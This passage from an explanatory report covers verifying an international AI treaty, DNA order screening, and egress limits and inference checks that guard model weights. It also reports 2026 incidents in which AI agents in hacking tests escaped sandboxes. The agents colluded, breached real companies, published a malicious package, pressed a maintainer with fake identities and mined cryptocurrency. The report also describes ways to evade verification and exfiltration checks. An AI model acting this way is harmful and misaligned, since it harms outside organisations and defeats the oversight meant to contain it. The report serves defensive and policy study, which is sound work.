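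One objection is that inspectors would steal trade secrets. AI Frontiers argues that these secrets already leak through spies, hackers and employees who change jobs. This argument is more persuasive for research ideas than for model weights, because a single stolen copy of the weights gives the thief the whole model. The plan also covers only the companies that inspectors know about, so it would still need chip tracking to rule out a second project elsewhere.

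People who work on a secret project may reveal it. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors and Google's on Gemini lists 1,254, so a violation on that scale would involve many potential whistleblowers. Baker and colleagues recommend that verifiers meet employees regularly in person, which makes it harder for a government to silence them. Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start quickly, but nobody knows how well they would work against a small, loyal and closely watched team. As AI systems take over more of the research, a project will need fewer people who know about it.

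### Checking what the chips are doing

The main technical check is to repeat a sample of the declared work. For a training run, it goes roughly like this:

1. The developer saves copies of the model at regular points during training, called checkpoints, and records the code and data it used between them.
2. The verifier chooses some of these intervals at random.
3. A computer that both sides trust starts from one checkpoint and repeats the training up to the next.
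4. The verifier compares the result with the developer's checkpoint, allowing for the small random differences that chips produce.

For inference, the verifier reruns a sample of the questions and compares the answers. In principle, the trusted computer reports only whether the work matched, so neither side has to reveal its model.

If a fraction f of the intervals is false and the verifier reruns n of them, the chance of catching at least one is

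P = 1 − (1 − f)<sup>n</sup>

With 5% of the record false, 60 reruns give a 95% chance of detection. With 1% false, it takes about 300.

A careful cheat would make the false part much smaller. Baker and colleagues describe an attack that joins records from separate training runs so that they look like one run, and only the join is false. If one interval in 10,000 contains the join, rerunning 300 at random has a 3% chance of finding it. Tests that take little compute could be run on every interval and might catch it instead. For example, a model should fit the data it saw most recently better than older data. Verifiers can also require a random starting point and a random order for the data. Researchers have done few experiments on these defences, and a random order doesn't suit reinforcement learning, where the model produces its own training data as it goes.

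The trusted computer has to be large. Repeating 3% of a training run the size of GPT-5's would take 1,000 H100s about 23 days. Both sides would also have to trust that nobody had planted a hidden weakness in those chips, even though they come from a supply chain that neither side fully controls.

#### Looking for undeclared work

Rerunning the declared work shows that it took place, but the data centre may also have done other work. Verifiers could use power meters and other sensors to estimate the total computing, then subtract what the owner declared.

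This subtraction is imprecise, because AI chips may run at anything from less than 1% to about 90% of their capacity. In a data centre with 100,000 H100s, an error of 5% equals 5,000 chips, enough to reach the treaty's limit in two days. Baker and colleagues accept errors of this kind because they are concerned with projects that use thousands of chips for months. Two thousand H100s running for three months would do about 1.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, or 15 times what MIRI's treaty would allow. Sensors good enough to detect such projects could therefore miss many of the runs that the treaty bans.

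According to *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a verifier would probably need to know more than a model's training FLOP or the split between training and inference. Developers can also disguise one as the other. In Scher and Thiergart's example, training uses 40% of a chip's capacity and inference uses 20%, so slowing training to look like inference would make it take twice as long. A determined state might tolerate that delay. They suggest that inspectors first measure a chip's power use while reading the code it is running. The inspectors could later monitor only the power use and investigate if the pattern changed.

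Scher and Thiergart also favour limits on the links between chips, with perhaps 128 chips in each group. Inspectors could confirm these limits by looking at the cables, without access to code. But *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* points out a possible way round them. Much of the computing in reinforcement learning is inference, which a developer could do openly with 95% of its chips while using a hidden 5% to update the model.

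Chips could also report directly on what they compute. This would give the most detailed evidence, but Baker and colleagues doubt that current chips are secure enough. In 2020, a graduate student with a laptop broke the security of an Intel component that had a high security certificate. If better security meant replacing the hardware, four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Separate devices that read the traffic between chips would make replacing the chips unnecessary, though the strongest versions would require manufacturers to redesign the equipment around the chips.

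#### How soon the checks could be ready

In November 2024 Scher and Thiergart estimated how long the main methods would take to prepare, assuming strong political support.

| Method | What it would show | Lead time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chip registry and physical counts | Declared chips are where they should be | Under 1 year |
| Joint monitoring of gates and perimeters | Nobody is moving chips in or out secretly | Under 2 years |
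| Power patterns, with temporary access to code | Chips are doing an approved type of work | Under 2 years |
| Secure processors added to existing chips | What each chip is doing | 1–3 years |
| New chips with better security | What each chip is doing, with fewer visits | 2–5 years |

These times are counted from the start of serious work, and funding has been small. Baker and colleagues found $4.1 million of grants in 2024 for one leading type of device, and a further $2 million to $10 million announced in 2025 for hardware mechanisms more generally. The engineering group Amodo, in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, reports that pilots are under way. *If you can't trust then verify* presents a draft design for monitoring a data centre but stresses that many parts still need extensive work.

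Harack, Trager and colleagues similarly judge, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, that states can't yet verify detailed rules about what data centres compute, but could do so after five years of serious effort. They assume that training across many small sites will work well and that algorithms will improve quickly, both of which would make verification harder. Their forecast also depends on governments paying for new monitoring equipment and a data centre that both sides trust. For now, a treaty would have to rely on people with access to buildings, records and staff.

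### The comparison with START

Supporters of inspections often cite the nuclear arms treaties between Washington and Moscow. The first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), signed in 1991, limited each side to 1,600 long-range missiles and bombers and 6,000 warheads. Under START, the two sides mostly counted the missiles and bombers and assigned a number of warheads to each type. Inspectors checked samples at military bases, and American monitors lived beside a Russian missile factory to watch what left it. Under New START, which ran from 2011 until February 2026, the two sides counted the warheads actually on deployed missiles, and each was allowed 18 inspections a year.

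Monitors could count new advanced AI chips at the factory more easily than anyone could count missiles hidden in a forest. A handful of companies make nearly all of these chips, mostly outside both the United States and China, whereas each side in START built weapons in its own factories. Scher and Thiergart also cite START's joint monitoring of gates as a model for data centres.

In most other ways, chips are harder to count than missiles. Nvidia shipped nearly four million data-centre chips in 2023, about 2,500 times the number of missiles and bombers START allowed each side. Chips are small, and a smuggler can sell them to ordinary businesses, while missiles sat in silos, submarines and other places that satellites could watch. Hundreds of thousands of chips are also already unaccounted for, and neither country had lost track of that many missiles before the START negotiations began.

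The larger difference is that verifying START rarely depended on knowing how a missile was being used, because a missile over the limit was a violation wherever it stood. An AI chip may be used legally one day and in a banned training run the next. AI Frontiers argues that countries able to count warheads in Siberia and North Dakota can also check work logs in Silicon Valley and Shenzhen. START shows that bitter rivals can admit each other's inspectors to sensitive places, but it offers much less help with the harder problem of checking a computation.

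### Why military sites are the hardest case

Inspectors entered nuclear bases under New START, but the host could cover the warheads, so inspectors could count them while learning little about their design. There is no equally simple way to protect the secrets of a military AI system. To check whether the system follows a rule, a verifier may need its code, its data or a record of what officers asked it. Any of these could reveal war plans or weaknesses that an enemy could exploit.

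Confidential computing might eventually allow inspections that don't expose the underlying data. This chip feature lets an agreed program examine encrypted data and release only the answer. The UK's AI Security Institute has piloted it with Anthropic, but Baker and colleagues expect that skilled attackers could break current versions. Military intelligence services are among the most skilled attackers, and they would control the building.

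Military bases are also good places to hide chips because they already have guards, secrecy and sometimes their own electricity. Scher and Thiergart note that the US Navy has at least 100 reactors, each able to supply tens to low hundreds of megawatts, enough to power thousands of chips. They recommend keeping AI data centres out of sensitive military facilities so that inspectors can check the chips without entering those facilities.

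Watching data centres would not help with weapons that contain AI. Drones and missiles move around, run small models and can receive new software after an inspector leaves. Harack and colleagues rate detailed rules for AI weapons as barely verifiable today and only somewhat more so after five years of work. Exempting military systems would make a treaty easier to sign, but a government could then carry out its most dangerous research under the exemption.

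### Physical steps outside the data centre

To cause physical harm, an AI system or a person using one would usually need something from a supplier, such as synthetic DNA, chips or experiments run in an automated laboratory. Suppliers can check these orders without knowing whether an AI was involved, so their checks are one of the few defences that still work after someone has released a dangerous model's weights.

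The value of monitoring orders depends on how unusual they are. The largest open models fit on 16 H100s, which cost about $64 an hour to rent at $4 per chip. A cloud company has no reason to be suspicious of such a small order. Operators of automated laboratories, where robots carry out instructions that customers send over the internet, can look more closely at each job, but they largely decide for themselves what to refuse.

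#### Screening DNA orders

DNA synthesis is the best-developed example. Most laboratories buy the DNA they need from specialised companies. Companies that screen orders use software to compare each one with the genetic sequences of dangerous viruses, bacteria and toxins, and they also check who the customer is. If the software finds a match, an expert reviews the order and can ask about its purpose or refuse it. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, have agreed to screen orders, and they say they represent about 80% of the world's DNA synthesis capacity.

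At the start of 2026 this screening was still largely voluntary. In 2024 the White House had published a framework requiring federally funded researchers to buy from companies that screen. It covered sequences of at least 200 letters, and the minimum was due to fall to 50 in October 2026. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, but they missed the deadline. The European Commission proposed mandatory screening in December 2025, and two US senators, Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar, introduced a bill with the same aim early in 2026.

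Tests have found serious gaps in screening. Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported in 2024 that, with the FBI's approval, they had ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 companies and received them from 36. In 2025 Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues at Microsoft and elsewhere reported using AI tools to redesign 72 harmful proteins. Screening software missed many of the new versions. After an update it caught about 97% of those most likely to work, though the team never made the proteins to test whether they worked.

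The Microsoft result is the more encouraging of the two, because developers fixed much of the problem once they knew about it. Better software alone won't make a company screen carefully, or screen at all. That would take a legal duty to screen, backed by regular test orders. Regulators would also have to cover machines that let laboratories make their own DNA, and give companies a way to warn each other about suspicious customers.

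## Limiting how much data can leave a data centre

An egress limit caps how much data can leave a protected computer system in a given time, whoever sends the data and whatever it contains. Applying it doesn't require anyone to judge whether an order is dangerous, as a DNA company must, or to work out what a computation is for, as an inspector must. Its main use is to stop anyone, including hackers, employees and the model itself, from copying out a model's weights. Stopping the first copy matters because nobody can later prove that every copy is gone.

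Limiting how much data can leave a data centre works because model weights are so large. Passwords, emails and source code are small enough to send in seconds, but the weights of a leading model can take up terabytes. *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration* points out that if nobody can carry a drive out of the building, the weights have to leave through its internet connection. The owner controls how fast that connection runs.

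The shortest time in which a thief could take the weights is

T = S / (k r)

where S is the size of the weights in bytes, k is the factor by which the thief can compress them, and r is the permitted rate in bytes per second. Suppose the weights take up 1 TB and the thief doesn't compress them. At 1 GB per second the theft takes 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes. At 100 KB per second it takes ten million seconds, or about 116 days. Tenfold compression would cut the 116 days to about 12. Thieves may be able to compress weights, so a limit needs a safety margin.

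The cap has to apply to the whole site. If 10,000 servers each sent 100 KB per second, together they would send 1 GB per second, enough to copy the weights out in 17 minutes. The cap also has to be enforced outside the servers, because an attacker who controlled them could switch off a limit set in their software.

In February 2024, Ryan Greenblatt described how an owner might limit outgoing data in Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*. All cables would pass through a single entrance. Splitters on the outgoing optical fibres would feed several independent meters, perhaps made by different manufacturers in case one had a hidden weakness. The cables would be too slow to carry the model's weights out quickly, even if every meter failed. The owner would also have to account for less obvious signals, such as information encoded in the timing of messages.

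### Which services can work under a limit

A text answer is much smaller than a model's weights. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) assumes an average of 2 KB per message, so 500 million messages would hold as much data as a 1 TB model. The table shows how much a limit protects such a model and how many answers it lets through.

| Limit for the whole site | Time to take 1 TB | Time with tenfold compression | Answers of 2 KB per day |
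| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 GB per second | 17 minutes | 1.7 minutes | 43 billion |
| 10 MB per second | 28 hours | 2.8 hours | 430 million |
| 100 KB per second | 116 days | 12 days | 4.3 million |

A limit of 100 KB per second would suit a company's internal research tool or a specialist service, but not a popular chatbot. One of Rinberg and colleagues' examples is a service that sends out a terabyte of text a day, and a connection that can carry that much text could also carry the model's weights out in about a day.

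Greenblatt expected the balance to be better for a developer's most powerful model. A developer that planned to generate vastly more text with a model than it had used for training would usually do better to spend more on training, so the total output should be no more than 10 to 100 times the size of the training data. Much of the text a model handles also comes from users and never has to leave the data centre.

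Greenblatt illustrated this with an imaginary GPT-6 that has 100 TB of weights and writes a short book for every person on Earth, about 8 × 10<sup>14</sup> tokens in all. Compressed to 0.1 bits per token, the books would take up 10 TB, a tenth as much as the weights, but at 1 bit per token they would take up as much as the weights. Redwood's small experiment got below 1 bit per token, but Greenblatt considers 0.1 unlikely without further measures. The imaginary model is also very large, and for a 5 TB model, even the optimistic 10 TB of books would be twice the size of the weights.

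Greenblatt, who is not a security specialist, estimated about a 25% chance that limiting outgoing data would cheaply force thieves to break into the building, and about a 60% chance that it would at least be a useful line of defence. The main uncertainty was how much text developers would generate, which they know much better than outsiders do.

Other kinds of output fit less well. One high-definition video stream needs about 5 megabits a second, which is six times the whole allowance at 100 KB per second. A 10 GB download would use the entire allowance for 28 hours. At research clusters, the limit would also slow legitimate transfers of the weights as much as it would slow theft. Researchers often need to move the weights, for example to save a copy at another site or to share a training run between buildings.

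One solution, which Redwood Research suggests, is to put researchers' servers next to the protected data centre and limit what leaves both. Researchers could then use the model heavily and send out only their results. A model's intermediate reasoning and rejected drafts can also stay inside unless someone needs to inspect them.

### Limits in use and in draft standards

#### Anthropic's controls

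Anthropic introduced egress limits in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections called AI Safety Level 3. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the limits as preliminary and more experimental than the company's other new controls. The aim was to lower the permitted rates over time until a thief would struggle to remove the weights before anyone noticed. Anthropic also found that setting the limits helped immediately, because staff had to learn what data was leaving its systems and why, which made suspicious traffic easier to spot.

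In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic still listed the limits among its ten notable controls on weight theft. It said they made removing "multi-terabyte" weights slower and easier to detect, a more modest claim than making theft infeasible. The August report kept them on the list, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), but Anthropic redacted caveats about six of the ten controls without saying which. Anthropic's descriptions also don't give a permitted rate, so outsiders cannot calculate T.

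As part of a security drive that began in April 2026, Anthropic set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). This closes routes that nobody needs and complements a rate limit, which restricts how fast a thief can send data through the routes that remain.

Anthropic has wavered over whether to go further and cut off the network. In May 2026 it was sceptical that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years, by which time powerful AI might exist. By October it had built prototype environments to measure how much productivity its staff would lose, and it now plans to run some inference systems in isolated environments "in the near future". It put much less work into the physical security that an isolated network would need.

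#### RAND's security levels and the SL5 standard

Security specialists often describe these defences using five levels from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation. Rinberg and colleagues summarise whom a system at each level can probably stop:

- SL1: amateurs.
- SL2: professionals who make a moderate effort or attack many targets at once.
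- SL3: cybercrime syndicates and insiders.
- SL4: most standard operations by the world's leading cyber institutions.
- SL5: most of those institutions' top-priority operations, although RAND's wording claims only that this is plausible.

Anthropic's protections are designed to stop criminals and corporate spies. They don't cover states that specifically target the company, or insiders with access to the weights. Anthropic is therefore aiming for roughly SL3, without full protection against insiders. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic says no leading AI developer can yet stop the most capable states.

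*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out what the highest security level might require. The preliminary draft assumes an attack equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. Developers would keep model weights in "Weight Enclaves", each inside a single building and on a network with no outside connection. Hardware would limit how fast data could pass from an enclave to the rest of that isolated network. The limit should hold even if every attempt at theft goes unnoticed.

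Under the draft, each organisation would choose its own rate based on the size of its model and the attackers it expects. To stay within the limit, it could remove a model's reasoning from its answers, combine results before sending them, or have the protected model write only a plan for an experiment, which weaker models outside the enclave would carry out.

A limit on outgoing data would severely restrict training across several sites. Enclaves could not connect to each other by network, and staff would have to use encrypted drives to carry any transfer above the limit. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that distributed training might become infeasible. One speculative alternative is to train separately at each site and exchange updates by courier once a day.

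The draft is mainly for a developer whose AI does research in-house, so it avoids the hardest case for egress limits, which is serving millions of outside customers. The group wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and its first version concentrates on buildings and hardware that take years to prepare. That version contains no measures designed specifically for a misaligned AI, but the egress limit would still apply to one, because a cable's capacity is the same whether an AI or a spy is sending the data.

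### Checking answers for hidden data

A busy service can't lower its limit on outgoing data below what its customers need, but it can make most of that data useless to a thief. An attacker who has taken over the servers might hide pieces of the weights inside ordinary answers, a technique called steganography. Simple filters can catch long strings of numbers, or text to which a language model assigns a low probability, but a skilled attacker can hide data in small choices of wording that look natural.

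Rinberg and colleagues found a better check, which relies on how language models choose words. At each step, the model calculates a probability for every possible token, and the software picks one using a random number. These numbers come from a seed, a starting value that always produces the same sequence. Anyone with the model, the question and the seed can therefore work out the expected answer almost exactly. A secure log records every question, answer and seed. A separate verification server secretly picks a random sample of the work and, as treaty verifiers would, reruns it, using a trusted copy of the model to calculate which token the software should have picked at each position. If the actual tokens differ too much from the expected ones, the security team investigates.

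Checking the answers takes less computation than writing them, because a model can process a finished text in one pass instead of producing it token by token. The sample can also be small. If the data centre sends out a terabyte of answers a day in 2 KB messages, an attacker who tampered with 1% of them would alter five million a day. Checking one answer in 5,000 would find about 1,000 of those.

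In Rinberg and colleagues' experiments, small rounding differences between runs left more than one plausible choice for about 2% of tokens. An attacker can hide data in those choices without standing out. A choice between two plausible tokens can carry one bit, so a 500-token answer, with about ten such positions, could carry about ten hidden bits. If the attacker could choose freely from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the same answer could carry about 8,300 bits.

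Rinberg and colleagues counted how many tokens the checker would accept at each position, which gives an upper limit on what any attacker could hide there. They did not test particular attacks, since a clever attacker could use a different one. They applied this method to four open models with 3 billion to 30 billion parameters, using 500 prompts from real conversations. For the largest model, an attacker could use less than 0.5% of the answers' capacity to hide data.

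If f is the share of the line that an attacker can use undetected, the formula becomes

T = S / (k r f)

For a 1 TB model that sends out 1 TB of data a day, f = 0.005 extends the time needed to steal it from one day to 200. Tenfold compression would cut that to 20 days. Even so, a service too busy for a strict egress limit would have weeks rather than hours to notice the theft.

The result holds only if the attacker cannot alter the log, corrupt the verification server, predict which answers the server will check or send signals by another route. An attacker could also search for prompts that leave more choices open than ordinary conversations do, and nobody knows how much that would help.

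The false-alarm rate is unclear too. It is given as below 1% in the paper's abstract and as 0.01% in its list of contributions. At 1% of tokens, an honest 500-token answer would contain about five false alarms, while at 0.01% only about one answer in 20 would contain any. The developer would have to decide how many suspicious tokens from one user or one machine justify an investigation.

The check confirms that an answer came from the right model running the right software. It would not detect a message that the model itself hid in the answer, which is a more basic limit on using the check to contain an AI.

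Anthropic reported in October 2026 that it had built a prototype of this kind of check and was running it on real customer traffic. As part of this work, it began cryptographically signing all its internal token traffic, which has already exposed one rare, harmless error. Anthropic's main worry was sabotage, and the project's original description, in its *Previous goals*, focuses on attackers who secretly modify a model after training.

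### Compressing the answers

Developers could also shrink the answers, which would let them lower the limit without turning customers away. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026), in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, tested three ways to do this, all of which place a small, less sensitive model outside the protected system.

The first method preserves the answer exactly. Identical copies of the small model run on both sides of the limit and predict each token of the answer. A token to which they assign a high probability takes very few bits to send, and a less likely one takes more. A general-purpose model compressed real chatbot conversations to 18% of their original size. Versions trained on particular topics, such as code or fiction, reduced this to about 10%.

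In the second method, the large model is asked to rewrite its answer as briefly as possible before the answer is compressed. On competition mathematics problems, this reduced answers to between 3.4% and 3.9% of their original size, about half the size achieved by compression alone.

The third method resembles the game Twenty Questions. The small model attempts the problem and generates ten yes-or-no questions about its attempt. The large model answers them, and the small model then revises its work. The large model can predict the questions by running its own copy of the small one, so only the ten answers, at one bit each, have to leave the protected system.

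The table applies these results to a 1,000-token answer and a limit of 100 KB per second. It excludes the extra data needed to address and deliver each message.

| Method | Size of the answer | Answers per day |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No compression | 16,600 bits | 4.2 million |
| Exact compression, adapted to the topic | about 1,660 bits | 42 million |
| Short rewrite, then compression | about 650 bits | 107 million |
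| Ten yes-or-no answers | 10 bits | 6.9 billion |

Exact compression is the most useful of the three for a general service, since customers lose nothing and the line carries ten times as many answers. However, both copies of the small model must calculate exactly the same probabilities, because a small rounding difference can garble the rest of the answer.

The results for the ten questions are less impressive than the compression. The small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, corrected between 7% and 72% of the problems that it first got wrong but a larger Claude model could solve. Much of this improvement came from Haiku checking its own work, since it did almost as well on most of the eight tests when it answered its own questions. Help from the larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, added at most nine percentage points, and Haiku did better without it on two tests. Opus could also see the correct solution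 while it answered in these trials, which wouldn't be possible with a customer's new problem.

Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues suggest a layered service in which more capable models face stricter limits. The most capable model might send out only yes-or-no answers, and a weaker one would write the text that customers read. This makes sense if danger rises steadily with capability, but the extra layer achieves little if the weaker model is already dangerous enough to need a strict limit. A thief could also use the same methods to fit more stolen text into each permitted bit.

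### What still gets through

An egress limit protects large files, but many dangerous things are small enough to leave quickly. At 100 KB per second, a one-megabyte program leaves in ten seconds and a 10 KB message in a tenth of a second. Any limit that allows a chatbot to work would also allow a persuasive conversation like those in Yudkowsky's role-plays.

An intruder who takes over the servers could also run the model there and send out only the results, without taking the weights. Redwood Research considers this less bad than losing the weights, because the owner can eventually detect the intruder and cut off access, but the intruder could still cause serious harm in the meantime.

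The code and methods used to train a model are also small enough to steal. Ten megabytes of source code would leave in under two minutes, and a rival with enough chips could use it to train a similar model. Thiergart and colleagues therefore also want to protect research and software, which requires vetting, access controls and surveillance of staff as well as a slow network connection.

A rival can also get around the limit through distillation, by collecting the answers it needs as an ordinary customer. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic's August 2026 risk report treats about 10,000 transcripts as enough for a successful attack if they also bring a real improvement in high-risk abilities. At 100 KB each, 10,000 transcripts would total one gigabyte, which could leave under the limit in less than three hours. Anthropic tries to make transcripts less useful to rivals by summarising the model's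 reasoning before customers see it. It expects closing such routes to make stealing the weights more attractive.

A limit only delays theft, and its value depends partly on how quickly the weights go out of date. Rinberg and colleagues argue that a theft lasting months or years may be pointless, because the model could be obsolete by the time the thief has all of it. That is a good argument about commercial value, but it is much weaker for a model that can help to make a weapon, because such a model remains just as dangerous after a better one appears. Redwood Research suggests regularly rearranging the weights without changing the model's behaviour, so that pieces stolen at different times don't fit together. The thief would then have to undo each rearrangement or start again.

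An AI agent with internet access can do damage without moving its weights out of the data centre. It can open accounts, send instructions to computers elsewhere or attack a website with a few kilobytes of text. To prevent this, a developer has to control which outside systems the agent can reach and what it sends to them.

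## How internet restrictions on AI agents held up in 2026

Network controls matter most when developers test how well a model can hack. In a typical test, called a capture-the-flag exercise, an agent tries to break into a target computer and retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag. To measure the model's full ability, testers switch off some of the safeguards in the customer version, such as classifiers that block malicious code. The sandbox then has to keep the agent away from other people's computers.

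In 2026, agents in several of these tests attacked real companies and people. OpenAI's agents got past a restriction, Anthropic's agents used a connection that was open by mistake, and a British government institute had deliberately given its agents internet access.

### OpenAI and Hugging Face

On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said that its own models had caused an attack on Hugging Face, although their test environment gave them no direct internet access. The agents could reach one internal service, which supplied software packages, and they were supposed to work separately. They overcame both limits and began to share what they found. On 8 July they got onto the internet, and from 11 to 13 July they broke into Hugging Face's production systems to look for answers to their exercise. They ran code on dozens of servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's August technical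 report. An internal research model did most of this, and GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part.

Hugging Face was the first to notice the intrusion, which its staff found with the help of a language model that picks out real threats from daily security alerts. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, an autonomous agent system had carried out the whole attack, but nobody yet knew which model it used. Staff first tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. They then ran an open-weight model on their own computers, which helped them work through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours.

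OpenAI took longer to realise what had happened. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the attack had affected its own data. OpenAI's security software raised an alert on 19 July, 11 days after the agents had reached the internet. The next day the two companies compared stolen credentials and concluded that they were probably investigating the same incident.

OpenAI had earlier warnings. Its *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the first unintended internet access to 26 May, and an internal team noticed some of this activity at about that time. On 27 June a security tool detected suspicious scanning, which staff traced to a hacking evaluation. The on-call team advised against stopping it, saying there was no need. The activity continued until it crashed the package service on 4 July. OpenAI rebuilt the service, closed the gaps it knew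 about and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. The agents were back on the internet the next day. The leaders who handled the July outage had not understood how much the agents were communicating with each other.

After the attack was discovered, OpenAI disabled the evaluation, initially blocked all outbound access from that research environment, removed its package service, and locked away the research model's weights. OpenAI now requires monitoring of the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it acts, whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. In late August, OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

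Another model, Claude Mythos Preview, had escaped a sandbox in the spring, but its testers had asked it to try. The researcher in charge learned of the escape from an email the model sent, according to Tech Newsday's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos model escapes test sandbox during testing* (2026). The test is much stronger evidence of what the model could do than of what it would do without being asked. However, the model also published details of its actions online, which went beyond its instructions.

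### A connection left open by mistake

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs in which Claude might have reached the internet. The review began on 23 July, and by the next day Anthropic had found three incidents, involving six runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) traces them to a misunderstanding with Irregular, an outside company that provided the test environment. The prompts said that Claude had no internet access, but the connection was open without either company knowing.

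In each incident Claude broke into the systems of a real organisation. In one, it reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public repository, and fifteen real systems ran it during the hour or so before the repository's security software removed it. The earliest of the three incidents dated from April, and the two organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not noticed the intrusions.

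This first search missed a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic staff found it in August among additional runs with internet access, while assembling transcripts for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models and had agreed to investigate independently. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan selected 9.2 million for Claude to review, and the review found the same four incidents and no others as serious. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* points out that almost no other developer could run a search on this scale.

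Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it had called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because Claude's written reasoning treated the real systems as part of a simulation. Its researchers then reran Mythos 5 from various points in the transcript, adding clearer signs that the systems were real. The model usually continued, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that Claude had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue. A newer research model had stopped its attack after realising that the target was real, but it kept going in most reruns, so its stopping the first time may have been luck.

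Telling an agent that it has no internet access does nothing to contain it, and gives it a reason to treat a real company as fake. Anthropic now wants its testing partners to phrase such limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet".

Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 model hacked an unnamed company during a test at the same supplier, Irregular, and Meta also blamed a misconfiguration, according to Risky Bulletin's *Meta's AI joins Anthropic and OpenAI in the hacky-hacky*. When several developers use one supplier, a mistake there can undo the containment of all their models.

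In August Anthropic admitted that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It has added a classifier that works in real time. If an agent aggressively probes the environment, tries to leave it or unexpectedly gets internet access, the classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic has also asked partners that test its unreleased models without the usual safeguards to do the following:

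- Allow no outside connection by default except to the model itself, and check this before every evaluation.
- Have the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox first, under close supervision.
- State which targets and actions are in scope.
- Confirm that the exercise has a solution.

Impossible tasks encourage agents to look for answers elsewhere. OpenAI's evaluation had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of its models had ever solved. These unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other during the attack.

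### Internet access given on purpose

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, let its agents use the internet so that they could download tools and work as a skilled human attacker would. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, one hacking evaluation in July consisted of 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

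Nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs went out of bounds, compared with one of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35. These figures are a poor basis for estimating a general rate because the runs influenced each other. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, along with accounts and instructions that later agents found and used.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press a maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but acknowledged that in several cases the outcome had depended on human vigilance rather than any technical barrier.

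AISI had chosen to have no network barrier in these runs, so there was none to fail. The agents never tried to break into AISI's other systems, and nobody had told them to leave outsiders alone. But AISI had no monitor designed to watch the evaluation as it ran. The unsanctioned behaviour began on 25 July, and the security team raised the alarm on 28 July, when it saw data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff stopped every run and isolated the machines within an hour. Later that day, AISI disabled access to the models for all users and briefed the National Cyber Security Centre, according to Out-Law, the news service of the law firm Pinsent Masons.

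AISI now requires its staff to justify internet access for each evaluation. It is adding finer network controls, which its other evaluations already had, to its hacking exercises. It is also adding monitors that can block an action as it happens.

Anthropic reported a milder group of cases in October. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of behaviour:

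- Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server.
- It submitted a sensitive form on a real website.
- It reached data that should have required a token or a fee.
- It got round limits in its own tool for fetching web pages.

Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local government agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House. The company considers these cases much less severe than the earlier ones, with minimal real-world effects.

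*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since ended live web access in its internal evaluations. This prevents accidents on live websites during testing but makes the tests less realistic. An agent tested without access to real websites may behave differently when a customer sends it to one. The change also doesn't cover Anthropic's everyday use of Claude, which led to some of the October cases.

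### Alarms on outbound traffic

Outbound traffic also reportedly exposed ROME, an agent that a research team affiliated with Alibaba was training on coding and other tasks. The team meant to keep the agent inside a sandbox. *Let It Flow* (2025), the paper on ROME, reports that Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of violations from the training servers early one morning. The traffic included attempts to reach the internal network and activity that looked like cryptocurrency mining.

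The team first suspected a badly configured network or an outside attacker. But the alerts recurred over several runs, at times when the agent was using tools and running code. Its logs showed that the agent itself had opened an unauthorised connection to an outside computer and used some of the training chips to mine cryptocurrency, although no prompt had asked for either.

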